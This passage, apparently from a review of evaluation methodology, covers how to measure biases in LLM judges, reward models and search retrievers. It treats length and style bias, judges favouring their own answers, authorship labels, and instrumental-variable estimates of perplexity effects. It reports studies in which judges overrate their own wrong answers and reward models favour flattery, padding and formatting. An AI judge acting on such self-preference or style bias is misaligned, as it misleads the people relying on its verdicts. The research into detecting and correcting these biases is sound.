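|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Two rewrites | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

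Eight answers are too few to measure length bias, but they show what the second rewrite does. Shortening the long answers lowered their average reward by 0.009, and lengthening them again recovered none of it. Perhaps length doesn't affect this model's rewards and the first rewrite did some other damage, or perhaps the first rewrite cut useful detail and the second replaced it with padding. The double-rewrite estimate measures the effect of the length that GPT-4o adds, which might differ from the effect of length in human answers.

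*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double rewrites for its five features and found that evaluators preferred the longer version in 60.1% of cases and the more structured one in 89.5%. Some preference for length therefore remains after the correction. RATE alone can't show whether this preference is a mistake, but averaged over the five features, the evaluators' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

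### Whether the method can measure familiarity

Rewriting by a language model usually makes text more predictable, as van Nuenen found in *Voice Under Revision* (2026). Van Nuenen asked three models to improve 300 personal stories while preserving their meaning. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8, measured with GPT-2, a small, older model. The average fell to 17.7 after rewriting by GPT-5.4 (22.6% lower), to 20.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (9.4%) and to 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro (4.5%).

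A request to change only one attribute might lower perplexity less, and a judge's own perplexities could differ from GPT-2's. The amount of visible editing is also a poor guide to the change in perplexity. Gemini changed the stories' style most but their perplexity least, while GPT-5.4 did the opposite. All three models moved 13 measures of style in the same direction, for example by using fewer contractions and more commas. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change in style by only 32%.

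Rewriting each answer twice helps an auditor who is studying length because both versions then share the same machine style, so the evaluator's preference for familiar text should largely cancel out. An auditor with access to the evaluator's token probabilities can check whether the longer and shorter versions are equally predictable.

However, the two versions have gone through the rewriter a different number of times, and a second pass may make text still more familiar. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase texts 15 times in succession. Each paraphrase was easier to predict from the one before, until the models mostly alternated between two similar wordings. One human sentence described 51 senators "steamrolling the opposition". In rounds seven to nine, the senators were "dominating the minority", then "overpowering"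 it, then "dominating" it again. At first, the original was hard to predict from its paraphrase, but in later rounds prediction was about equally easy in both directions. The first rewrite of a human text therefore differs in kind from later ones. The same pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues switched between models.

Van Nuenen also found that some of the original style can survive a first rewrite. A program that compared stylistic features matched GPT-5.4's rewrites to the right originals 14.3% of the time, against 0.3% by chance. For Gemini, the figure was 1.0%. A trace that survives both rewrites does no harm, because both versions contain it, but one that fades gradually will be stronger in the first rewrite than in the second.

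If the second rewrite raises the reward by k, the estimate is too high by k for answers that started with the attribute and too low by k for those that started without it. These errors cancel when the two groups are the same size, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* always started from the plain version, so that version was rewritten twice and the altered one only once. Still, k may be small there because GPT-4o also wrote the originals. An auditor could add a third rewrite and check whether comparing the second with the third gives a different estimate.

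Using familiarity itself as the attribute W is much harder, because a model asked for less familiar wording may still produce text that is more predictable than human writing. Suppose a judge scores typical machine wording 0.5 higher than typical human wording, and adds only 0.1 more for even more predictable wording. If both rewrites are at least as predictable as typical machine text, the auditor will report an effect of at most 0.1 and miss the 0.5 difference between human and machine wording.

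The two rewrites are also unlikely to be exact opposites. A model can make an answer more familiar by correcting mistakes and choosing common phrases. When asked to make it less familiar, the model may choose rare words, strain for metaphors or lose coherence, as the high-temperature stories did.

In a study of vowels, RATE cancels out spelling corrections because they appear in both versions, but it can't cancel them out in a study of familiarity. Changing "wsa" to "was" makes a review more predictable, which is part of the change the auditor asked for, but it also makes the review better, so quality and familiarity remain confounded.

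### Choosing a different rewriter

If the rewriter comes from the judge's own model family, both rewrites will resemble the judge's writing. The double-rewrite estimate for length can still be correct if the reward is additive, but a single-rewrite test, which compares one rewrite with the human original, would be badly misleading because any preference the judge has for writing like its own would distort the estimate. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had language models produce their own versions of 2,245 human-written résumés and then act as judges. After controlling for content quality, they found that major models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own versions over the human ones.

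A rewriter from another family might avoid the problem, but the résumé results for pairs of models were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own versions to Llama 3.3's, while GPT-4o did not consistently prefer its own.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 choices that five models made between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6) than expected from each writer's general appeal and each judge's general preference for model-written text. Yet all five models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. This doesn't prove that the models chose them because they were familiar, but it suggests that using a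 rewriter from another model family won't remove whatever appeals to all the models.

Human rewriters would avoid adding machine style. Reber and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark in which people edited restaurant reviews to change the opinion about one aspect, such as the ambiance. People also correct mistakes they notice, so a second rewrite could still help, but two human edits of every answer would cost far more than using GPT-4o.

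A fixed rule offers more control. A program that expands "don't" to "do not" changes nothing else, and reversing the rule restores the original exactly, so one rewrite is enough. But few attributes can be changed by such a rule. Contractions are only a small part of what makes text familiar, and a program that replaced common words with rare synonyms would often change the meaning.

### Using rewrites to train reward models

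*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that uses rewrites to train reward models. A language model first lists the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

Crome also pairs answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. If Δ is the difference between their rewards and σ is the Bradley–Terry win probability, the training penalty is

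−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ is 0, and rises to 1.13 when Δ is 2. The penalty is therefore larger when a reward model scores one of the irrelevant answers higher for its length or style. Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, but point out that a paraphrase may accidentally change the answer's quality.

Crome raised the accuracy of one reward model on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, from 81.2% to 87.8%. It also beat earlier methods on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, including paraphrases and answers with irrelevant additions. Crome doesn't require a list of the features that the reward model should ignore. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* listed such features, then trained reward models against altered versions of answers. This reduced conflict with human votes from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but increased it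 slightly for lists and flattery, where the training overcorrected.

Crome's quality pairs compare an original with a single rewrite, so only one answer in each pair has the rewriter's style. Pairs with an improved rewrite train the reward model to favour that style, and pairs with a worsened rewrite train it to do the opposite. These effects cancel only if they are equally strong. If improved rewrites are more common, the training could create a preference for machine-styled text, although the tied pairs should weaken it. Comparing two rewrites, as RATE does, would reduce this risk.

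Srivastava and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version of Crome, in which a rewrite changes one aspect of quality and nothing irrelevant. They acknowledge that real rewrites differ, for example when making an answer clearer also changes its length.

### Naming the attribute first

RATE can't find a bias that the auditor hasn't thought of. If a judge favours answers that open with a disclaimer, an auditor who tests length, sentiment and complexity may find nothing wrong. Testing more attributes improves the chance of finding the bias, but a clean result applies only to the attributes tested.

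The auditor also has to define each attribute precisely. "Make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" call for different changes, so rewrites based on them measure different effects. Some attributes don't suit every text. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, its rewrites described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". An evaluator might give such a rewrite a lower score because it sounds odd, regardless of how it scores negative sentiment.

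Crome's unrelated questions offer a partial way around this. Two answers about exercise are equally useless as replies to a question about tax, so a preference between them can't reflect how well they answer the question. An auditor could collect an evaluator's choices between many such pairs without first choosing a bias to test for. If the evaluator kept choosing one model's answers, something about that model's writing would have to explain the pattern, either familiarity or something like clearer prose, which the auditor may count as quality. The preference might also matter less in ordinary use, when one answer is plainly better.

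## Disguising an answer's style and authorship

If a judge favours its own answers because it recognises them or finds them familiar, disguising them should weaken the preference. An auditor can reword the judge's answer, rewrite the competing answer in the same style, or put both into a third style. Unlike a test of length or tone, these methods don't require the auditor to know which feature of the writing the judge favours.

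### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose one of four options and gave a short reason. A judge then compared its own answer with a competitor's, in both orders. They kept the pairs where exactly one answer was correct and the judge made the same choice both times. They were most interested in pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, because any vote for itself was then a mistake.

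Stronger judges overrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 voted for its own answer in 73% of pairs but was right in only 66%. When Mahbub and Feng asked judges which answer they had written, the judges tended to claim the wrong answers they had voted for (a correlation of 0.63). Recognition may cause the preference, but judges might also claim an answer as their own because they agree with it.

Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, then replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. Judges recognised their own answers and mistakenly voted for them less often. These results come from four judges that Mahbub and Feng added later.

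| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong | After two synonyms | Recognition of its own answers | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mistral hardly ever recognised its own answers to begin with, yet its accuracy improved most, so recognition seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the recognition figures cover all pairs and the accuracy figures cover only some.

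Familiarity, rather than recognition of authorship, could explain why a judge responds to synonyms substituted into its own text. A model's own text is close to the wording it finds most probable, so a synonym usually reduces the text's predictability to that model more than a similar change would in someone else's text. Some detectors of machine-written text rely on this, and Mahbub and Feng took the idea of small changes from them. A judge that favored predictable text would therefore respond to the synonyms even if it could not tell who wrote the text.

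### Whether the answer got worse

A clumsy synonym could also lower a judge's preference for its own answer by making the answer worse. Suppose the judge's log-odds of preferring its own answer are δ + b, where δ is the answer's real advantage and b is the judge's bias. If the disguise lowers quality by h and bias by r, the log-odds fall by h + r. For an outside judge with no bias towards either answer, the log-odds fall only by h.

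For example, if the judge chose its own answer 60% of the time before the disguise and 50% afterwards, its log-odds fell by 0.41. If outside judges went from 45% to 43% on the same pairs, their log-odds fell by 0.08. The difference, 0.33, is the estimated reduction in bias. This assumes that the outside judges respond to quality as strongly as the judge does and don't share its preference for familiar text. If they did share it, the subtraction would remove part of the bias too.

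Mahbub and Feng made this comparison, and every judge's choices changed more when the altered answer was its own. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions. Five people judged each pair, and Mahbub and Feng found no difference in quality. If the 2,500 judgments were independent, their standard error would be one percentage point, so a preference of three points for the originals would probably have shown up. Judgments of the same pair are not independent, so the true standard error is larger, but any damage from the synonyms was probably small.

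Weakening a judge's preference for its own answers doesn't always make it more accurate, because this also removes some of its votes for correct answers. Overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3. A judge that is right in two thirds of pairs benefits from favouring its own answer when it is unsure.

Code allows a stricter check, since running a rewritten program can confirm that it still behaves the same way. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle solutions written by two Llama models, which also served as judges, and discarded the 2% whose outputs changed. When GPT-3.5 Turbo's solution was correct and the judge's own was wrong, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55% after restyling, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 26% to 35%. Against Mistral 7B, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy stayed at 22%, while its recognition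 of its own code rose from 33% to 56%. The tests don't measure whether the restyled code was as readable as the original.

### Rewriting the competitor's answer

Mahbub and Feng then removed more of the difference in style by having each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers would sound like the judge. If judges favour their own answers because of familiar wording, this should have weakened the preference further. Instead, judges recognised their own answers more often and cast more mistaken votes for them.

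Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, judges choose the answer whose content they agree with. A judge that chose option B after reading the passage will probably still think B is right, whoever argues for it. This is familiarity with an answer's content, and a paraphrase that keeps the meaning can't remove it. It is also partly appropriate, since a judge asked for the correct option should vote for the one it believes is correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* supports this interpretation. On the same reading task, only one of three judges favoured its own wrong answers more than other models' wrong answers.

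Damage to the text could also explain the result. The synonyms altered the judge's answer and the paraphrase altered the competitor's, and in both cases judges became less likely to choose the altered answer. The results from outside judges and human raters make damage an unlikely explanation for the synonym result, but Mahbub and Feng report no such checks for the paraphrases. A judge that rates the competitor's answer as wrong may paraphrase its argument badly.

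Having a third model do the rewriting would avoid this problem. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 this way for their translated answers, and told it to drop anything in the judge's own response that hinted at which answer the judge preferred.

Mahbub and Feng also set style against belief by swapping the reasons, so that the judge's wrong option came with a reason written by the competitor and the competitor's correct option came with one written by the judge. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option, which Mahbub and Feng attribute to the judges' preference for their own writing. The weaker judges moved towards their own wrong option. But differences in argument quality would produce the same pattern. A strong judge's reason for the correct option is probably more convincing than a weaker competitor's reason for the wrong one, while a weak judge often sees a stronger model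 arguing for the judge's wrong option.

Paraphrasing a text often fails to hide which model wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five models had written a text. It was right 97.8% of the time on the original texts, 91.4% after another model had paraphrased them, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarisation. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, combined paraphrasing with the removal of formatting, punctuation, capital letters and the words at each end of the text. Accuracy in telling eight models apart fell from 81.4% to 55.9%, still far above the 12.5% expected by chance. These classifiers were trained on labelled examples, so a judge may not notice the same traces, but an auditor can't assume that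 a paraphrase has hidden the author.

### Restyling both answers

If a rewriter changes only one of the two answers, any damage it does affects only that answer. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an attractive or a humorous style, then recalculated their DBG score. This score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel gives them.

| Judge | Opponent | New style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
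|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Chen and colleagues removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel because it did the rewriting. With it on the panel, the two Llama models had scored 21.6 and 0.4 before any restyling. Changing the panel moved the larger model's score by 2.9 points, more than restyling did.

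Adding the two models' scores removes the panel from the calculation. The panel's win rates for the two models sum to 100, so

DBG₈ + DBG₇₀ = w₈ + w₇₀ − 100,

where w₈ and w₇₀ are the win rates that the 8B and 70B models give their own answers. The sum before restyling is 22.0 with either panel, and it falls to 8.6 afterwards. The two judges therefore disagreed much less about the restyled answers, whatever the panel thought.

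That could happen without any bias. Suppose the 8B model judges at random, while the 70B model always picks the better answer. If the 8B model's answers are better 28% of the time, they win 50% of the time with the first judge and 28% with the second, a difference of 22 points. If DeepSeek-V3 corrects some of the 8B model's mistakes while rewriting its answers, so that they are better 41% of the time, the difference falls to 9 points.

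Chen and colleagues checked whether rewriting changed the answers' content by plotting embeddings of the answers before and after, and the two sets largely overlapped. This suggests that the answers kept their topics, but a corrected error or a missing step would hardly change an embedding. An auditor could check for such changes by having outside judges compare each answer with its rewrite.

*A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that paraphrasing by a language model pulls a text towards that model's own style. A rewriter related to the judge could therefore make both answers equally familiar to the judge, which would lower the DBG score without changing the judge's preference for familiar text.

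### Checking that the substance survived

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) checked their rewrites more thoroughly. They took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 produce 15 versions of each. Some changed only the presentation, for example by making an idea wordier, more confident or more visionary. Others removed substance, added a logical flaw or added useful detail.

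Their style index is the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled idea and the score of a plain paraphrase. It averaged 0.57 points for four general-purpose judges. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.19 points, and feasibility scores changed by 0.70. A wordy version may be less clear, so perhaps only some of the change in clarity scores is bias, but wordiness shouldn't make an experiment more or less feasible. Because the index ignores the direction of each change, random variation in scores also raises it.

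The versions with altered substance test whether a judge can detect a real difference. The four judges scored the stronger version higher in only 50% of such pairs, with ties counted as failures. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style index of just 0.08 when it also saw related literature, but it never scored the stronger version higher. It gave nearly everything the same score, so an auditor who had tested only restyled versions would have thought it unbiased.

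Two people then compared restyled ideas with the originals. Ji and colleagues report that the restyled idea kept the original's substance in 93.1% of 320 pairs and its perceived quality in 90.9%. Their breakdown by style covers 240 pairs and gives slightly lower averages of 92.5% and 89.7%. The share judged equal in quality was highest for plain paraphrases (95%) and lowest for the most heavily promotional versions (82.5%).

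An auditor can use such figures to limit how much of a score difference a change in quality could explain. Suppose a judge scores promotional versions 0.35 points higher on average, and quality changed in 17.5% of pairs. If the judge is unbiased, the whole rise comes from those pairs, so their scores must have risen by an average of 0.35 / 0.175 = 2 points. The auditor can look at those pairs and see whether an increase that large is believable.

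Human raters can also show how much of a judge's preference people share. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred the markdown-formatted version of an answer 57% of the time. Four of the five LLM judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. An auditor who accepts the human figure as the value of good formatting would count only a judge's preference above 57% as bias.

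Raters shouldn't know who wrote the texts. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked people to choose between literary passages by humans and by AI. They chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the labels were reversed.

### Separating a label from the text

A similar experiment on judges can isolate the effect of stated authorship. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, so the wording did not depend on which model was choosing. The choices still differed enough for a classifier to identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

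For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. One selection in each pair was by the judge and the other was by another model. The judge then scored every selection three times labelled as its own and three times labelled as another language model's. The average scores, out of 7, were as follows.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
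|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score of an identical selection by about 0.43. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

The true source made almost no difference, but this isn't evidence against self-preference, because the researchers matched selections on the judge's own earlier scores, which would already include any preference for its own choices. The result mainly confirms that the matching worked.

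A repeat of the experiment used 90 research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had put into a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12, so the label doesn't make a judge more generous on every criterion.

Real model names can affect judgments because they carry reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), one score for Claude's text dropped from 60% to 18% when a false label attributed it to Gemini. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared judges' rankings of the same medical answers with the true names hidden and shown. Judges ranked their own answers 1.24 positions higher than outside judges did when the names were hidden, and 1.15 positions higher when they were shown. A model may not connect its product name with itself as readily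 as it understands "your own". The outside judges also saw the names, so the effect of any reputation that all the judges agreed on would cancel out. Hiding the names doesn't solve the problem, since judges favored their own answers about as much without them.

### Crossing author, style and label

A judge's own answer usually has the judge's content and style, and sometimes its name. A factorial design varies these separately. The auditor takes one answer by the judge and one by another model, and has a third model rewrite each in both styles. Each of the four texts then appears with each of two author labels, which makes eight versions per question. The third model rewrites even the texts that keep their original style, for the same reason as in the double-rewrite correction.

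| Comparison | Kept the same | Cause it isolates | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yours" against "another model's" | Content and style | Stated authorship | The label is not evidence of quality |
| The judge's style against the other model's | Content and label | Style | Both styles are equally good |
| The judge's content against the other model's | Style and label | Content, including beliefs and approach | The content is equally good |

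Comparing the judge's scores with those of outside judges allows weaker assumptions about quality. Suppose the judge scores both its own content and its own style 0.5 higher than the other model's. If outside judges favor the same content by 0.3 and the same style by 0.1, the judge's excess preference is 0.2 for content and 0.4 for style. The excess for content could still be justified if the judge knows something about the subject that the outside judges don't.

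The assumption that labels carry no evidence of quality can also fail. A strong model that has good reason to think its answers are usually better can treat the label "yours" as evidence that an answer is good. The auditor can test this by also labelling answers as the work of an unnamed model of equal ability.

The eight versions also show whether the causes reinforce one another. A judge might believe the label "yours" only when the text sounds like its own writing. The label would then matter more for text in the judge's style than for text in the other style. Story selections can't show this, because they have no style of their own.

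Before interpreting a small effect of style, the auditor should check that the rewriting changed the answers in ways the judge can detect. If the judge recognises its own answers as often as before, and their perplexity has hardly changed, the disguise has failed and the result is little evidence about bias. If the disguise worked, the comparison covers every stylistic feature the rewriter changed, including ones the auditor never thought of, but it can't show which of them the judge favours.

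## Using document source as an instrumental variable

Rewriting a text changes more than its predictability. In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of predictability with an instrumental variable, a tool economists use when they can't measure every confounder. They studied search retrievers rather than judges. A retriever scores each document for its relevance to a query, and earlier work had found that many retrievers score a language model's rewrite above the human original.

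### How an instrument works

In *Instrumental Variables*, Imbens (2014) explains the method with data from New York's Fulton fish market, where the economist Kathryn Graddy recorded one dealer's sales of whiting on 111 days. A regression of log quantity on log price has a slope of −0.54, which suggests that a 10% price rise reduces sales by about 5.4%. But demand is an unmeasured confounder, because on days when many people want fish, both the price and sales may be high.

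Comparing stormy days with other days can avoid this problem. Storms at sea make fish scarce and raise the price, but they shouldn't change how much fish buyers want at a given price. The log price averaged 0.04 on the 32 stormy days and −0.29 on the other 79, while the log quantity averaged 8.27 on stormy days and 8.63 on the others. If storms affect sales only through the price, a rise of 0.33 in log price caused a fall of 0.36 in log quantity, so the slope is about −1.1, twice as steep as the regression's.

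Stormy weather is the instrument in this example. In Wang and colleagues' study, the instrument is a document's source (a human original or a model's rewrite), the suspected cause is perplexity, and the outcome is the relevance score.

| Condition | Fish market | Document source |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the instrument changes the suspected cause | Storms raise the price | Rewriting lowers perplexity |
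| Independence: the instrument is unrelated to the confounders | Storms don't favour days of high demand | Originals and rewrites cover the same subjects |
| Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the suspected cause | Storms don't keep buyers at home | Rewriting changes nothing else that affects the score |
| Monotonicity, needed if effects vary: the instrument never pushes the cause the wrong way | Storms never lower the price | Rewriting never makes a document less predictable |

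Data can confirm relevance, and random assignment can ensure independence, but neither can guarantee exclusion. *Labour by Design* (2022) gives the example of the American draft lottery, which economists have used to estimate how military service affects later earnings. The lottery numbers were random, but if some men with unlucky numbers left the country to avoid the draft, the lottery may have changed their earnings even though they never served.

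### The ratio estimator and two-stage least squares

Let Z be 1 for a rewrite and 0 for an original, let P be log-perplexity, and let S be the score. Suppose

S = a + γP + u,

where γ is the effect of log-perplexity and u contains quality and everything else that affects the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with Z gives

Cov(S, Z) = γ · Cov(P, Z) + Cov(u, Z).

Independence and exclusion together make the last term zero. Relevance means that Cov(P, Z) is not zero, so we can divide by it:

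γ = Cov(S, Z) / Cov(P, Z).

If a share p of the texts are rewrites, each covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two group averages. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving

γ = (average S of rewrites − average S of originals) / (average P of rewrites − average P of originals).

The fish calculation used this ratio. Because the ratio doesn't include quality, the method is attractive to an auditor who can't measure it.

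Two-stage least squares gives the same estimate using two regressions. The first regresses P on Z to get each text's predicted log-perplexity, P̂. The second regresses S on P̂. With a binary instrument, P̂ takes only two values, the average for originals and the average for rewrites, so the second regression fits a line through two points, and its slope is the ratio above. The method also allows control variables and several instruments at once. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) applied it to votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to estimate how position, reputation and social influence bias voters.

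If γ varies across texts, the ratio is an average of the separate effects, weighted in proportion to the change in each text's log-perplexity. Monotonicity requires these changes to have the same sign; otherwise some weights are negative and the ratio can have the wrong sign. Suppose rewriting lowers one text's log-perplexity by 1, with γ = −0.2, and raises another's by 0.5, with γ = −1. The first score rises by 0.2 and the second falls by 0.5, an average change of −0.15. Log-perplexity changes by −0.25 on average, so the ratio is +0.6, even though higher perplexity lowers the score of both texts.

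### The temperature experiment

Wang and colleagues first used Llama-2-7B to rewrite human-written documents at different sampling temperatures, with the prompt "Please rewrite the following text". They measured perplexity with BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words, and scored the documents with ANCE, one of six retrievers in the study.

Lower temperatures gave lower perplexity and higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was below −0.8 on each of three collections. These correlations use the averages at each temperature, and averaging removes most of the variation among individual documents. They also measure how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is.

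Three annotators checked the rewrites against the originals for 20 queries at each of six temperatures in each collection. By majority vote, the two versions were equally relevant in 356 of 360 cases, and the rewrite was more relevant in the other four. Wang and colleagues still expected small differences in meaning to distort a direct regression, so they used document source as an instrumental variable.

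### The 18 estimates

The estimates below use only documents relevant to the query. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Retriever | DL19 (general search) | TREC-COVID (biomedicine) | SCIDOCS (scientific articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32* | −1.69* | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa | −28.15* | 2.42 | −6.42* |
| ANCE | −0.52* | 0.09 | −0.23 |
| TAS-B | −0.96* | −0.48* | −0.39 |
| Contriever | −0.02 | −0.05* | −0.02 |
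| coCondenser | −0.69* | −0.32* | −0.26 |

Ten of the 18 estimates are significant, and all ten are negative. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. The two positive estimates, for RoBERTa and ANCE on TREC-COVID, are not significant. Only one of the six SCIDOCS estimates is significant. The sizes of the estimates can be compared along a row but not down a column, because each retriever scores on its own scale.

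With a strong instrument, testing whether γ is zero is nearly the same as testing whether originals and rewrites have the same average score. The ten significant results are therefore good evidence that rewriting changed the scores, but attributing the change to perplexity requires the exclusion condition to hold.

Wang and colleagues also propose a mechanism. These retrievers start as language models trained to fill in missing words and are then trained further for search. In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers prove that changes to a document's internal representation that make its words easier to predict also raise its relevance score. The proof replaces one of the network's nonlinear steps with a linear one and assumes that training for search leaves intact the part of the model that predicts words.

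### Subtracting the estimated effect

Their correction method, Causal Diagnosis and Correction, takes 128 documents from the DL19 training data, has a language model rewrite them, and estimates γ for the retriever. It then adjusts each new score:

corrected score = original score − γ̂P.

Since γ̂ is usually negative, less predictable documents gain the most from the correction. Wang and colleagues applied it to the top ten results for each query. They measured bias as ranking performance for human-written documents minus that for rewritten ones, expressed as a percentage of the average of the two. A negative figure means that the retriever favours rewrites.

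| Retriever | DL19, before → after | TREC-COVID, before → after | SCIDOCS, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 → 5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | −36.3 → 4.5 | −48.1 → −10.5 | −30.9 → 32.1 |
| ANCE | −21.0 → 35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → 26.3 |
| TAS-B | −49.2 → −10.0 | −73.4 → −37.4 | −1.9 → 23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → 1.6 |
| coCondenser | −19.0 → 9.6 | −68.0 → −45.4 | −6.0 → 1.1 |

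The correction shifted the measured bias towards human documents in all 18 cases. It reduced the bias in 13 of them but overshot in the other five, leaving a larger bias in the opposite direction. Ranking performance fell by more than two points only once, when BERT dropped from 53.7 to 45.9 on TREC-COVID. On a fourth collection, with rewrites by Llama-2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the correction reduced the bias in 19 of 24 cases.

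These successes don't show that perplexity caused the bias. Human documents tend to have higher perplexity, so a correction that rewards high perplexity will promote them whatever made the retriever prefer the rewrites. For example, ANCE's estimate on TREC-COVID was slightly positive, which would call for a small correction in the other direction. But the correction used the negative estimate from DL19, and it removed nearly all of the bias.

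### Whether rewriting acts only through perplexity

Wang and colleagues assert the exclusion condition in an appendix but do not test it. Their annotators compared only relevance, and a rewrite can be just as relevant as the original and still be easier to follow. They acknowledge in their discussion that rewrites may be more coherent and more pleasant to read.

Suppose that rewriting lowers log-perplexity by 0.5 and raises the score by 0.4. The instrumental-variable estimate is 0.4 / −0.5 = −0.8. If 0.3 of the gain came from better clarity, only 0.1 came from predictability, and the true effect is 0.1 / −0.5 = −0.2. The estimate is four times too large. In general,

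estimate = γ + d / ΔP,

where d is the part of the score change that bypasses perplexity and ΔP is the change in log-perplexity. Dividing by a small ΔP magnifies the error. Rewriting changed Wang and colleagues' perplexity measure by about −0.4, so every 0.1 of score gained by another route would push the estimate down by 0.25.

More documents won't reduce this error. But if the auditor can bound d, the formula gives a range for γ. In the example, if human ratings suggest that clarity contributed between 0 and 0.3, the effect of log-perplexity is between −0.8 and −0.2.

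Other researchers have found several routes besides perplexity by which a document's source could affect its score. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) report in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* that rewrites also use rarer, more specific words and are often shorter. Lengthening the rewrites changed the size of the retrievers' preference but did not reverse it, so length is at most part of the explanation. Over 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and score ranged from −0.033 to −0.021 across five retrievers, three of which Wang and colleagues had also tested. Perplexity therefore accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. It could still have a causal effect, because most of the variation presumably comes from whether a document matches the query at all.

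Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, removed that variation by comparing each human document with its own rewrite. They also measured perplexity with the retriever's own encoder, to which they reattached BERT's word-prediction layer. If low perplexity explained the preference, the more predictable version should usually have scored higher. It did so in close to 50% of pairs or fewer for every retriever they tested. For Contriever on a collection of scientific claims, the figure was 42.2% before training on a large set of search data and 46.1% afterwards. The reattached layer may measure perplexity poorly after the encoder has changed, which would push the figure towards 50% but wouldn't easily explain a result below that.

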